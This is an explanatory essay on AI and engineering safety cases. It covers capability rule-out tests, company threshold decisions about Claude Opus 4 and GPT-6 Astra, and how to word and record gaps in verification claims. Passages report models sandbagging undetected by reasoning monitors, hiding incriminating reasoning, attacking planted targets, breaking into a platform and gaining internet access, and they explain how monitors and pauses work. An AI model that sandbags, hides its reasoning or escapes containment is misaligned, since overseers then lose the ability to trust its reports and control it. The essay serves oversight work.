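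The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds, though a more faithful account of the model tightened them. The main obstacle was small, patternless errors in the weights. A short proof cannot cover each error separately, so it has to use the worst case for all of them, and these worst cases add up. A larger model would have many more such errors. These proofs also concern average accuracy, and a model that is right on 99% of inputs could still do something dangerous on the rest.

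Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues obtained a guarantee for a much larger model in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) by treating the network as a black box. Their filter, a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, labels prompts as harmful or safe. An attacker tries to fool it by adding up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The method runs the filter on the full prompt and on 20 shortened versions, made by deleting the last token, the last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 prompts must be the attacker's original, so if the filter recognises the original as harmful, the method blocks the prompt whatever the attacker added.

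This guarantee covered 92% of the harmful prompts in the test. The method also wrongly flagged 6% of safe prompts as harmful. Like any passed check, the guarantee applies only to what was checked. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request or adds 21 tokens, and it concerns what the filter blocks, not what the model behind it can do.

### Tests that can only clear a model

AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the company promises stronger protections for any model that has it. Testing the ability directly would be slow, and sometimes dangerous or illegal, so companies often use a rule-out test, which is an easier task that any model above the threshold should manage. For example, a model that cannot answer textbook questions about virology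 cannot guide a novice through making a weapon, but one that can answer them may still be unable to, because the work also takes equipment, practice and the correction of many mistakes.

A low score therefore supports the claim that a model is harmless because it lacks the ability to cause harm, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call an inability argument. A high score only removes that argument. Google DeepMind's policy allows for this with "alert thresholds". According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, reaching a threshold leads to a response plan, which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve.

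The strength of the evidence depends on two rates. Let c again be the share of harmless models that the test clears, and let m be the share of dangerous models that it clears by mistake. For a sound check, m is 0. A low score multiplies the odds that a model is harmless by c/m, and a high score multiplies them by

(1 − c)/(1 − m).

The table applies this to a model that its developers think is 90% likely to be harmless. The rates are invented.

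| Test | c | m | Confidence after a low score | Confidence after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the threshold | 0.6 | 0 | 100% | 78.3% |
| The same test with poor prompting | 0.6 | 0.2 | 96.4% | 81.8% |
| Too easy for current models | 0.05 | 0 | 100% | 89.5% |

Poor prompting makes low scores less reliable, and companies rely on low scores to release models without extra protections. The test in the bottom row has a different problem. As models improve, nearly all of them score high on an old test, whether or not they are dangerous, so a high score is very weak evidence of danger. "We cannot rule it out" may then mean only that the test no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. The general improvement is itself a reason to think danger more likely, but developers should include it in the prior and defend it there.

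### How a low score can be wrong

No one has proved that m is 0 for these tests. A model may have an ability that the testers fail to bring out. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the protections for each model to the model's abilities. In October 2024, the company recorded in the log that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the testers take the best of several attempts. Anthropic believed that the risk of substantially underestimating the models' abilities was low.

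The omission can matter a lot for some tasks. If a model writes a working exploit (code that uses a security flaw) on 5% of its attempts, a tester who gives it one attempt per task records a score of about 5%. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994) and can run the code to see which attempt worked. Repeated attempts help an attacker much less when success is hard to recognise.

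Companies can allow for such errors by leaving a margin. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer, so that its tests would give warning while a model was still one-sixth of the scale at which it would become dangerous. In the same log, Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

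A model can also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports tests of this on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. When researchers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, which are programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, it could underperform in evaluations without the monitors catching it. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra respected security restrictions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

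So the tests show that Astra can sandbag undetected, but not that it does so unprompted. This is still a problem for a test meant to rule out danger, because a low score could reflect sandbagging that the monitor missed. It also makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the flags depend on that reasoning, the count could be lower because Astra misbehaves less or because the monitor catches less of its misbehaviour.

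### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to decide how to handle a model it could not clear. Its policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 added defences against more capable attackers, including criminal groups but not states. A model needed ASL-3 if it reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one.

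Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without finding that the model had reached the threshold. In its report on the decision, it wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections" of that level. Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for ASL-3 for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but for Opus 4 it ruled out only the need for protections beyond ASL-3. The company promised to keep testing the model and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

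This wording describes the model carefully but the policy less clearly. Anthropic described the higher level as *required* whenever it had not determined that a model was far enough below a threshold. It then described its decision as proactive, under a policy that *allows* it to err on the side of caution. A reader cannot tell whether the company had to apply the higher level to Opus 4 or chose to. The distinction would matter if Anthropic later wanted to remove the protections without having determined whether the model was far enough below the threshold, since it can drop voluntary protections more freely than required ones.

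Users lost relatively little by the decision. The new filters targeted extended help with weapons, not single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters might occasionally block legitimate questions. The security measures mostly affected Anthropic's staff, who had to work under more than 100 controls meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as the weights.

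### The AI research threshold

Another of Anthropic's thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, the policy required an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Below the threshold, the company only had to show that the model lacked the ability.

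On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It wrote that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". These included asking its own researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague. Unlike a proof, such an assessment depends on whom the company asks, and its employees have a stake in the answer.

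Anthropic did not want to rely on those assessments alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that one, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 with the February statement. In the report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic thus did much of the work that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, though it maintained that the model had not. This makes the safety case less fragile, because a separate argument about the model's behaviour would remain if the researchers were wrong about its ability. Both arguments could still fail if the model can hide its abilities and also behave well only under test.

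Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all the company's deployed models. Version 3.2, in April, let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.

The updates also changed what the company was trying to rule out. Version 3.0 described the AI research threshold as AI doubling the rate of progress, which readers pointed out was ambiguous. Version 3.1 clarified that the company meant the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall, not the productivity of its researchers. The two can differ widely, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A statement that a model is "below the threshold" therefore needs to include the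 policy version, just as a proof needs to include the exact property being proved.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI settled an inconclusive result of this kind in the summer of 2026. Under its policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

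On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that "we cannot rule out" this level of ability in Astra, a model still in development. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, from preliminary evaluations and expert judgement. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

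OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then reported on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen some of those flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

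Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that took over the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. A working exploit resembles a counterexample because anyone with the right set-up can run it and see the result, however the model came to write it. OpenAI still had to use judgement because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, which a few successes alone cannot establish.

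After this finding, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was safe because it lacked dangerous abilities, so the case for releasing it two days later rested on its safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Additional filters and access limits were meant to stop what the model did not refuse. To test whether Astra would attack a system unprompted, the company placed tempting targets around very hard tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of one set of tests, and Astra never did. This is better evidence than a count of flags because the test records what the model does rather than what it writes about its actions, although a model that recognises the trap could still pass.

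### Safety cases for training runs

A model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and Astra's possible abilities as reasons for a two-week pause in some training. If monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

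This rule treats an undecided alarm as a real one, which is reasonable when a pause does much less harm than a break-in. However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

In September, OpenAI went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. The company doubted that it could make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned behaviour. The guidelines partly address the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers write safety cases only for finished models.

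Under 卜, a safety case must cover how the training discourages misconduct and how the company confines and monitors the model. The training team has to look for signs that the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour, which directly affects whether a low score can be trusted. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

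The dissenting report on each case must also assess the risk independently. The Chinese wording does not specify whether the report's author is another member of the training team or comes from a different team. Someone from a different team would be better, since a colleague on the same run has the same deadlines. The three leaders who can each veto the run are the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist.

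Giving each reviewer a veto makes a wrong approval less likely and a false alarm more likely. If each of the three would stop a dangerous run 70% of the time, and they judged independently, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. If each would also stop a safe run 10% of the time, 27% of safe runs would be vetoed. But the reviewers read the same case and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss the same things, which makes the chance of all three missing a dangerous run higher than 2.7%. The guidelines, as 卜 describes them, give no veto to anyone outside the company's leadership.

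OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, the company has since introduced safety cases, and requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. It relies mainly on confining the model during research, on behavioural tests and close monitoring once staff use it, and also on safeguards against misuse after release.

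According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, training now runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The company can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, not counting the time needed to notice a problem and give the order. Under the August rules, the monitoring system could take up to 30 minutes to issue an alert, and staff had another 30 minutes to decide whether the alert was false.

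### Treated as dangerous or found dangerous

When a company protects a model as if it were dangerous, people begin to describe the model as dangerous, and it becomes hard to tell what the company has found out. OpenAI's own statements are an example. On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had "assessed" its previous models at the "High" level for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. On September 1, it referred to the first model it had "treated as" High, which was released in February. A reader can't tell from these two phrases whether the February model had shown the ability or OpenAI had merely been unable to rule it out. Between those dates, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that Astra "may have" a critical level of ability, using a word for findings to describe a possibility.

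Some of these labels began as planning assumptions. Coulton (2025) reported in the Bloomberg news item *OpenAI* that the company was assuming its new models could pose a high risk. This assumption is sensible for planning, but it is not evidence about any particular model.

A government that wants to know whether AI can already help people make biological weapons learns little from a company's decision to apply ASL-3 protections. If the company later removes them without publishing its tests, outsiders cannot tell whether new tests cleared the model or the protections became inconvenient. A company may also lose interest in the answer once the protections are in place, because a clear finding of danger would be bad publicity and a clear finding of safety would take expensive work. Anthropic promised further tests of Opus 4 but set no date for a conclusion. These policies are largely voluntary,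 and the company that writes one usually also judges whether it has complied.

The defence of precaution is nevertheless strong, because protecting a model requires much less evidence than calling it dangerous. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, K the cost of the protections, and H the harm they would prevent if it is. The protections are worth their cost when

qH > K.

If H is 1,000 times K, this holds for any q above 0.1%. At that ratio, a company whose model is 2% likely to be dangerous should protect it, but would be wrong to announce that it is dangerous. In Astra's case, OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it reached a finding. If it had waited, it would have spent that time developing the model under weaker security. Anthropic says that applying ASL-3 early also let it test and refine the protections before it needed them.

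The inequality can fail if K is large or the protections work badly. OpenAI at first limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and it expected its safeguards to interfere with legitimate work, including finding and repairing security flaws, more than it ultimately intended. If defenders lose a useful tool while attackers find another, the restriction could do net harm.

None of this requires the blurred wording. The inequality justifies a decision at a stated level of doubt, and acting on that decision does not reduce the doubt. OpenAI published one statement about Astra when it could not rule out the ability and another when it had evidence of it, so readers can date the change. The later announcement gives no such date for the model that OpenAI "treated as" High in February.

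## How to word the claim and record the gap

Most readers of a safety case will see only the engineer's written claim, so its wording should let them work out what the checks returned and where the claim rests on something weaker than a proof.

Suppose the property to be proved is that the drone's collision-avoidance network always gives the same advisory as the lookup table, and that the checks gave the same results as in the earlier worked example. Of the inputs expected in use, 92% fall in boxes with a proof, 1% in boxes with a counterexample, and 7% in undecided boxes. The network agreed with the table in all 3,000 random tests of the undecided boxes.

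### Where each result belongs in the argument

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters central to Assurance 2.0, their method for building and assessing such cases. They distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence does not justify the claim. A counterexample rebuts the claim that the network always agrees with the table. If the disagreement could cause a collision, it also rebuts the claim that the drone is safe. An undecided result only undercuts the argument for agreement, which relied on a verifier's proof that is missing for 7% of use.

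*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) adds undermining defeaters, which are reasons the evidence itself may be unreliable. The fault in the auto_LiRPA library was one, because it cast doubt on proofs engineers already had.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives rules for how a defeater affects a claim. Every claim counts as true, false or unsupported. If a defeater proves correct, the claim it targets normally becomes unsupported, because the defeater may have exposed only a gap. The claim becomes false only if the defeater is the claim's exact negation. A counterexample meets this condition, because "the network disagrees with the table on some input" is the negation of "the network never disagrees with the table".

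A false subclaim does not, however, make the claim it supports false. Suppose the case argues that the drone is acceptably safe because the network always agrees with the table. If the claim about the network is false, the claim about the drone is unsupported, but the drone may still be safe for some other reason. Concluding that it is unsafe would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. In a real example, 35 networks violated the second ACAS Xu property, but the researchers judged their behaviour acceptable.

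A refuted property and an undecided one can leave the top claim with the same status, but the author has to respond to them differently. If the property is refuted, the defeater is correct, and the author has to change the argument or the system. If the property is undecided, the author next has to investigate whether the defeater is correct.

Three values can't show how much an undecided result matters. A claim is "unsupported" whether the verifier that failed to prove it was crude or precise, so the author also has to report how often the verifier passes safe models.

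### How much doubt may remain

An undecided result leaves an assurance deficit, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues define in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* as a gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence. Evidence that filled the gap might support the claim or contradict it. The paper lists four ways to reduce a deficit: changing the design, limiting how people use the system, adding an independent line of evidence, or collecting more evidence of the kind already there. No project can remove every deficit, so the paper recommends matching the effort to the risk, which depends on how likely contrary evidence is and how badly it would damage the rest of the argument.

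Assurance 2.0 requires every defeater to be resolved or accepted as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the risks from these doubts into four levels.

| Level | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt alone exceeds the threshold for concern | No |
| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many together could exceed it | Only if the whole class is manageable |
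| Manageable | The number and combined severity of the minor doubts are below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Many similar doubts are trivial even when taken together | Yes |

Their example of a minor risk is an item that a static analyser could not decide and a person then reviewed. They write that "10 might be OK, but not 100" of these items. A short calculation supports this. If each reviewed item has an independent 1% chance of being a real error, 10 items have a 10% chance of containing at least one, and 100 items have a 63% chance.

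Suppose the drone's undecided 7% consists of 700 boxes that each receive 0.01% of use. Each box is a minor risk in ordinary traffic. The random tests show that the boxes together produce at most about 7 disagreements in 100,000 inputs, which is manageable if the threshold is higher. But a single box is a significant risk if an adversary can repeat one encounter at will.

These labels are only as reliable as the threshold used to assign them. The Nimrod team also labelled a remaining risk, calling it "Tolerable". An author who writes "manageable" should therefore state the threshold and show the calculation.

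### Showing the gap in a diagram

Many authors draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a rectangle is a claim, a circle refers to evidence, and arrows connect claims to their support. A hollow diamond under a claim marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has deliberately left it without a supporting argument.

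For the drone, the author could draw three claims: the network agrees with the table in the proved boxes, the table replaces the network in the refuted boxes, and the network agrees with the table in the undecided boxes. The third claim gets the diamond until the author adds the test results. The diamond doesn't show whether nobody has tried a proof or three verifiers have tried and failed, so the author has to say which in words.

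The notation also has an oval for assumptions, statements the author intentionally leaves unsupported. Moving the claim about the undecided boxes into an oval would make the diagram look finished without adding any evidence.

Since 2021 the standard has included a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for anything a challenge has defeated. SCSC warns authors to aim each challenge at the right part of the diagram. A counterexample should point to the claim. When a verifier reports an undecided result, the report is usually accurate, so the challenge should point to the arrow that connects the report to the claim.

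Hawkins and colleagues recommend drawing two arguments. The safety argument covers how the system controls each hazard. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the safety argument, and a small black square on an arrow marks where the confidence argument applies. The drone's fallback to the table belongs in the safety argument. The verifier's version, its record on safe networks and the quality of the traffic data belong in the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues found that mixing the two produces long, rambling arguments whose weak points are easy to miss.

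If the safety argument and the confidence argument are separate, a busy reader may read only the safety argument, so the claim itself should also include the main limits on confidence.

### Four ways to respond to the same result

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) breaks each statement in a safety case into an object, a property and an environment. In "the autopilot software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software and the property is fitness for purpose. This breakdown is a good way to test wording, because a misleading claim often widens one of the three without evidence for the wider version.

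#### Make no safety claim until every item is closed

The claim could read:

> The design team does not yet claim that network version 4 is safe to use. The network disagrees with the lookup table on some inputs in boxes that receive 1% of expected use. In boxes that receive another 7%, the team has found neither a proof nor a disagreement.

A reader may infer that the network needs a repair or a fallback for the 1%, but nothing about how it behaves in the 7%. "The network failed verification" would lead many readers to assume that it misbehaves in all 8%. "Verification is 92% complete" is too optimistic, because it suggests that the team needs only more time, although this version can never pass in the refuted boxes.

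The best argument for waiting is that nobody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Airbus engineers aimed for this when they kept tuning Astrée until no false alarms remained, and readers can take such a claim at face value. The main objection is that an incomplete verifier may never close every item, even if the network has the property. Meanwhile the drones fly without collision avoidance, which in the earlier example meant 10 collisions a year instead of 2. A team under pressure to close its items may also start relabelling them.

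#### Claim safety only for the proved part

When the evidence for a claim falls short, SCSC tells authors to narrow the claim and then to revise every higher claim that depends on it. For the drone, this gives:

> In every listed box, the network's advisory matches the lookup table. The listed boxes account for 92% of expected use. For every other input in the operating domain, the drone uses the table instead of the network.

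If the proofs are correct and the drone recognises the boxes reliably, the combined system of network and table agrees with the table throughout its operating domain. Writing "The network is formally verified for the operating domain" would be misleading, because only the combined system has this property. The claim that the table itself prevents collisions is separate.

With this response, the claim needs no estimate of how likely the network is to be right in the undecided boxes, but the drone needs another way to handle the remaining 8% of inputs. If it has no room for those table entries, the author can still claim agreement in the listed boxes, but the drone can't avoid encounters outside them. At one decision per second, about five decisions a minute would fall outside the claim.

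#### Claim safety with stated confidence from other evidence

Suppose the drone has room only for the table entries that replace the network in the refuted 1%. The author can then use the random tests to cover the undecided 7%:

> The lookup table replaces the network in every box with a known disagreement. In traffic like that of the 2026 survey, the network gives an advisory that disagrees with the table on at most 7 in 100,000 inputs overall, with 95% confidence. Proofs cover 92% of use. For the undecided 7%, the figure rests on 3,000 random tests. The figure does not apply to deliberate attacks.

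A reader may infer a limit on the average rate of disagreement in similar traffic, but not that any particular flight will be free of disagreement. To infer that the drone is acceptably safe, the reader also needs to know how often a disagreement leads to a collision.

"Verified with no known violations" would be badly misleading, even though each half is defensible. The team did run a verifier, and the drone no longer uses the network in any box with a known violation. But most readers would conclude that a proof covers all use, when the checks found violations in 1% of use and were inconclusive for another 7%.

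The argument for this response is that it uses all the available evidence and lets each reader apply their own threshold. The claim contains two numbers that readers can easily confuse. Barrett and colleagues compare them to a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sunshine and also know that such predictions come true 19 times out of 20. In the drone's claim, 7 in 100,000 is the forecast and 95% is the confidence in it.

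Bloomfield (2024) offers a cautious way to combine them, which takes the worst possible rate for the part that is in doubt:

expected rate = claimed rate × confidence + worst rate × (1 − confidence).

In the worst case, the network disagrees with the table on all the undecided inputs, which make up 7% of all inputs. If a reader treats the 95% as the probability that the claim is true, the formula gives 0.00007 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.05, or about 357 in 100,000. Almost all of this comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false.

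The same 3,000 tests support a weaker claim of at most 16 in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence. For that claim, the formula gives only 23 in 100,000, so the weaker claim serves a cautious reader better. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this kind of trade when high confidence in a strong claim isn't achievable. Both results are far too pessimistic in this example, because a network that was wrong on every undecided input could not have passed 3,000 tests.

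The main objection is that tests cannot support very strong claims. Catastrophic failures in airliners must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing a single system for that long would take about 115,000 years. Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. Without it, n hours of testing with no failure give only about an even chance of another n hours with no failure. If assessors are already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, and can justify that confidence, the same tests make another 10n hours without a critical failure likely.

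#### Treat the system as unsafe and add protections

An operator can also plan for a bad network without claiming to have one:

> The operator does not know whether the network disagrees with the lookup table in the undecided boxes, so the operator plans as if the network could give a wrong advisory in any encounter. The drones fly only over uninhabited land, in airspace closed to other operators. While both restrictions hold, a wrong advisory could destroy drones but should not injure anyone.

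A reader can conclude from the restrictions that the risk to people is controlled, but not that the network is dangerous. Writing "The operator restricted the network because it is unsafe" would present a precaution as a finding. Anthropic avoided this when it applied protections to Claude Opus 4 and stated that it had not determined whether the model required them.

This response needs very little evidence about the network, which is the best argument for it. It still works if the verifier has a bug, the traffic changes or an adversary finds an undecided box. The main objection is the lost benefit, because a drone that may fly only over empty land cannot deliver anything to a town. The claim now also depends on the protections, which need evidence of their own. For example, the operator has to show that the drones cannot stray out of the closed airspace.

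#### Choosing between them

If the drone can carry the table entries for the whole 8%, claiming only the proved part is the best of the four responses, because it gives the strongest claim and takes only some memory. If the drone can carry entries only for the refuted 1%, the operator can combine the claim based on random tests with the flight restrictions, then relax the restrictions as experience accumulates. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach for airliners. On the first day of service, assessors need confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months, and that experience then supports confidence over a longer period. Waiting makes sense if the missing proofs are likely to arrive soon.

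### What the record must contain

The claim has to be short, so the details behind it need a separate record. The table gives an example, with invented details, for the drone whose safety claim is based on proofs and random tests.

| Item | Entry for the drone network |
|---|---|
| Property and scope | The advisory of network version 4 agrees with the lookup table, for the input ranges in the attached file |
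| Result counts | Proved 92%, refuted 1%, undecided 7% of expected use, with the number of boxes for each |
| Reasons for undecided items | Timeouts (5% of use) and loose bounds (2%) |
| Measured pass rate on safe models | The verifier proved 93% of boxes that a slower tool had proved for version 3. The true rate is probably lower, because the sample omits safe boxes that the slower tool could not prove |
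| Searches made | An attack on every undecided box and 3,000 random tests found no disagreement. The same attack found 80% of the faults planted in a test network |
| Remaining risk | At most 7 disagreements in 100,000 inputs in ordinary traffic, with 95% confidence. No limit under attack |
| Who accepted it | The head of flight safety, on 1 December 2026, because the threshold for this fleet is 20 in 100,000 |
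| What would reopen the question | A new network version, any disagreement in service, a fault in the verifier, or undecided inputs above 10% of use in any week |

The record also needs to include the numerical assumptions and tool versions, as it would for a passed check. Without the last row, people tend to keep accepting a risk after their reasons for accepting it no longer apply.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a similar record for each defeater, with the reason for raising or dismissing it, its possible impact, and the assumptions the author used to judge it. Reasons matter most when an author dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer cannot otherwise check the decision. In the drone's record, the risk estimate assumes that future traffic will resemble the 2026 survey. If a new delivery depot opens nearby, a reviewer who sees that assumption will know to question the estimate.

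### Confirmation bias and selective reporting

People who argue for a living that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists this confirmation bias among the known weaknesses of current practice, along with writing safety cases after the fact or treating them as paperwork. He proposes a process in which authors look for ways the system may not be safe.

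Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a second team write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. The second team's task is easier in one respect, since a single strong defeater is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a completely independent team may raise objections that have little to do with the original argument. Barrett and colleagues want some of the challengers to come from outside the company. The dissenting report that OpenAI now requires for training runs is a step in this direction, but its author works for the company.

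Feakins and colleagues are wary of a related proposal in the AI literature to have reviewers read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. They point out that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. This is a fair objection to the name and the history, but it doesn't show that an organised opposing argument would fail to expose errors.

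Selective reporting can mislead even when every statement in a safety case is true. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. These figures seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but they left out the aircraft that had not returned. The statistician Abraham Wald inferred that those aircraft had been hit in the engine, and advised putting armour where the survivors had no holes.

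A report that lists only passed checks has the same defect. Suppose a team checks 20 properties, proves 12, refutes 3 and leaves 5 undecided. "We have proved 12 safety properties" is true, but the reader needs the other eight results to judge the system. The simplest safeguard is to fix and date the list of properties before the first check, then report a result for every entry. If the team later rewrites a property because the check failed, both versions should stay on the list.

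The percentage of boxes with a proof can also change without new evidence. Suppose 92 of 100 boxes have a proof. If the engineer cuts each proved box in half, she has 184 proved boxes out of 192, and the share rises from 92% to 96%. Shares of expected use are better than shares of boxes because cutting a box in half doesn't change how often the drone meets the encounters inside it.

Counts of defeaters have the same weakness. Diemert and colleagues describe a way to express confidence by writing the number of resolved defeaters beside the total, so 5|10 means five of ten are resolved. An author can turn 5|10 into 45|50 by adding and resolving 40 trivial doubts while the five serious ones remain open. *Defeater Cards* warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. Listing the open defeaters by name, with their severity, makes this trick much less effective.

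### When nobody reads the list

A complete record of gaps may be so long that nobody reads it. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading any of the reports, and Hawkins and colleagues found that volume alone can hide a missing part of an argument. An author could bury a serious gap among hundreds of harmless ones and later point out that it was in the record.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. A single score would be much easier to read, but a score of 90% could describe a case with many small doubts or a case with one potentially fatal doubt, and these need different decisions.

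It is better to put the gaps in order and group those that share a cause. Thousands of timeouts on the same kind of input can be one entry with a count. Barrett and colleagues rank defeaters for investigation by how much each could lower confidence, whether it could break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be correct, and how much work it would take to settle. But the work needed should not affect a gap's place in a summary for decision-makers, because a gap that is hard to settle can be just as dangerous as an easy one. Barrett and colleagues also recommend pictures over text for executives without a technical background. For the drone, a bar divided into 92%, 1% and 7% would show the main facts at a glance.

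The front page could then contain the claim, the three result counts, the few largest gaps and the name of the person who accepted them. Whoever writes this page can leave out something important, so a reviewer should also pick entries from the full record at random and examine them closely. If one entry in ten has a bad justification, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one bad entry.

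### Safe because nobody found a fault

Feakins and colleagues object that the literature on frontier AI presents a system as safe because its developer cannot find any problems with it. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and crash-free tests are only one part of the argument. On this view, "no known violations" is weak support for a safety claim even when true, because it describes what the developer knows without giving a reason why violations should be absent.

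The objection is weaker when engineers have measured how often the search finds faults. AI developers also have fewer design decisions to cite than aircraft makers, because nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from its training. They do have some, such as the training changes Feakins and colleagues mention, which limit what a model can do with chemical or biological weapons. Before reporting any tests, a safety case could explain why such a change should work.

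Feakins and colleagues also respond to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They accept that a case can become "paper safety", an exercise that merely confirms a decision.

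Failed checks strengthen the argument for starting a safety case early. A team that retrains its model and searches again after every failure may eventually get a clean result without having removed the fault, just as a developer can rerun a statistical test until it passes. A safety case that begins with the final model would report one search and no violations, leaving out the earlier failures that a record kept from the first model would include.
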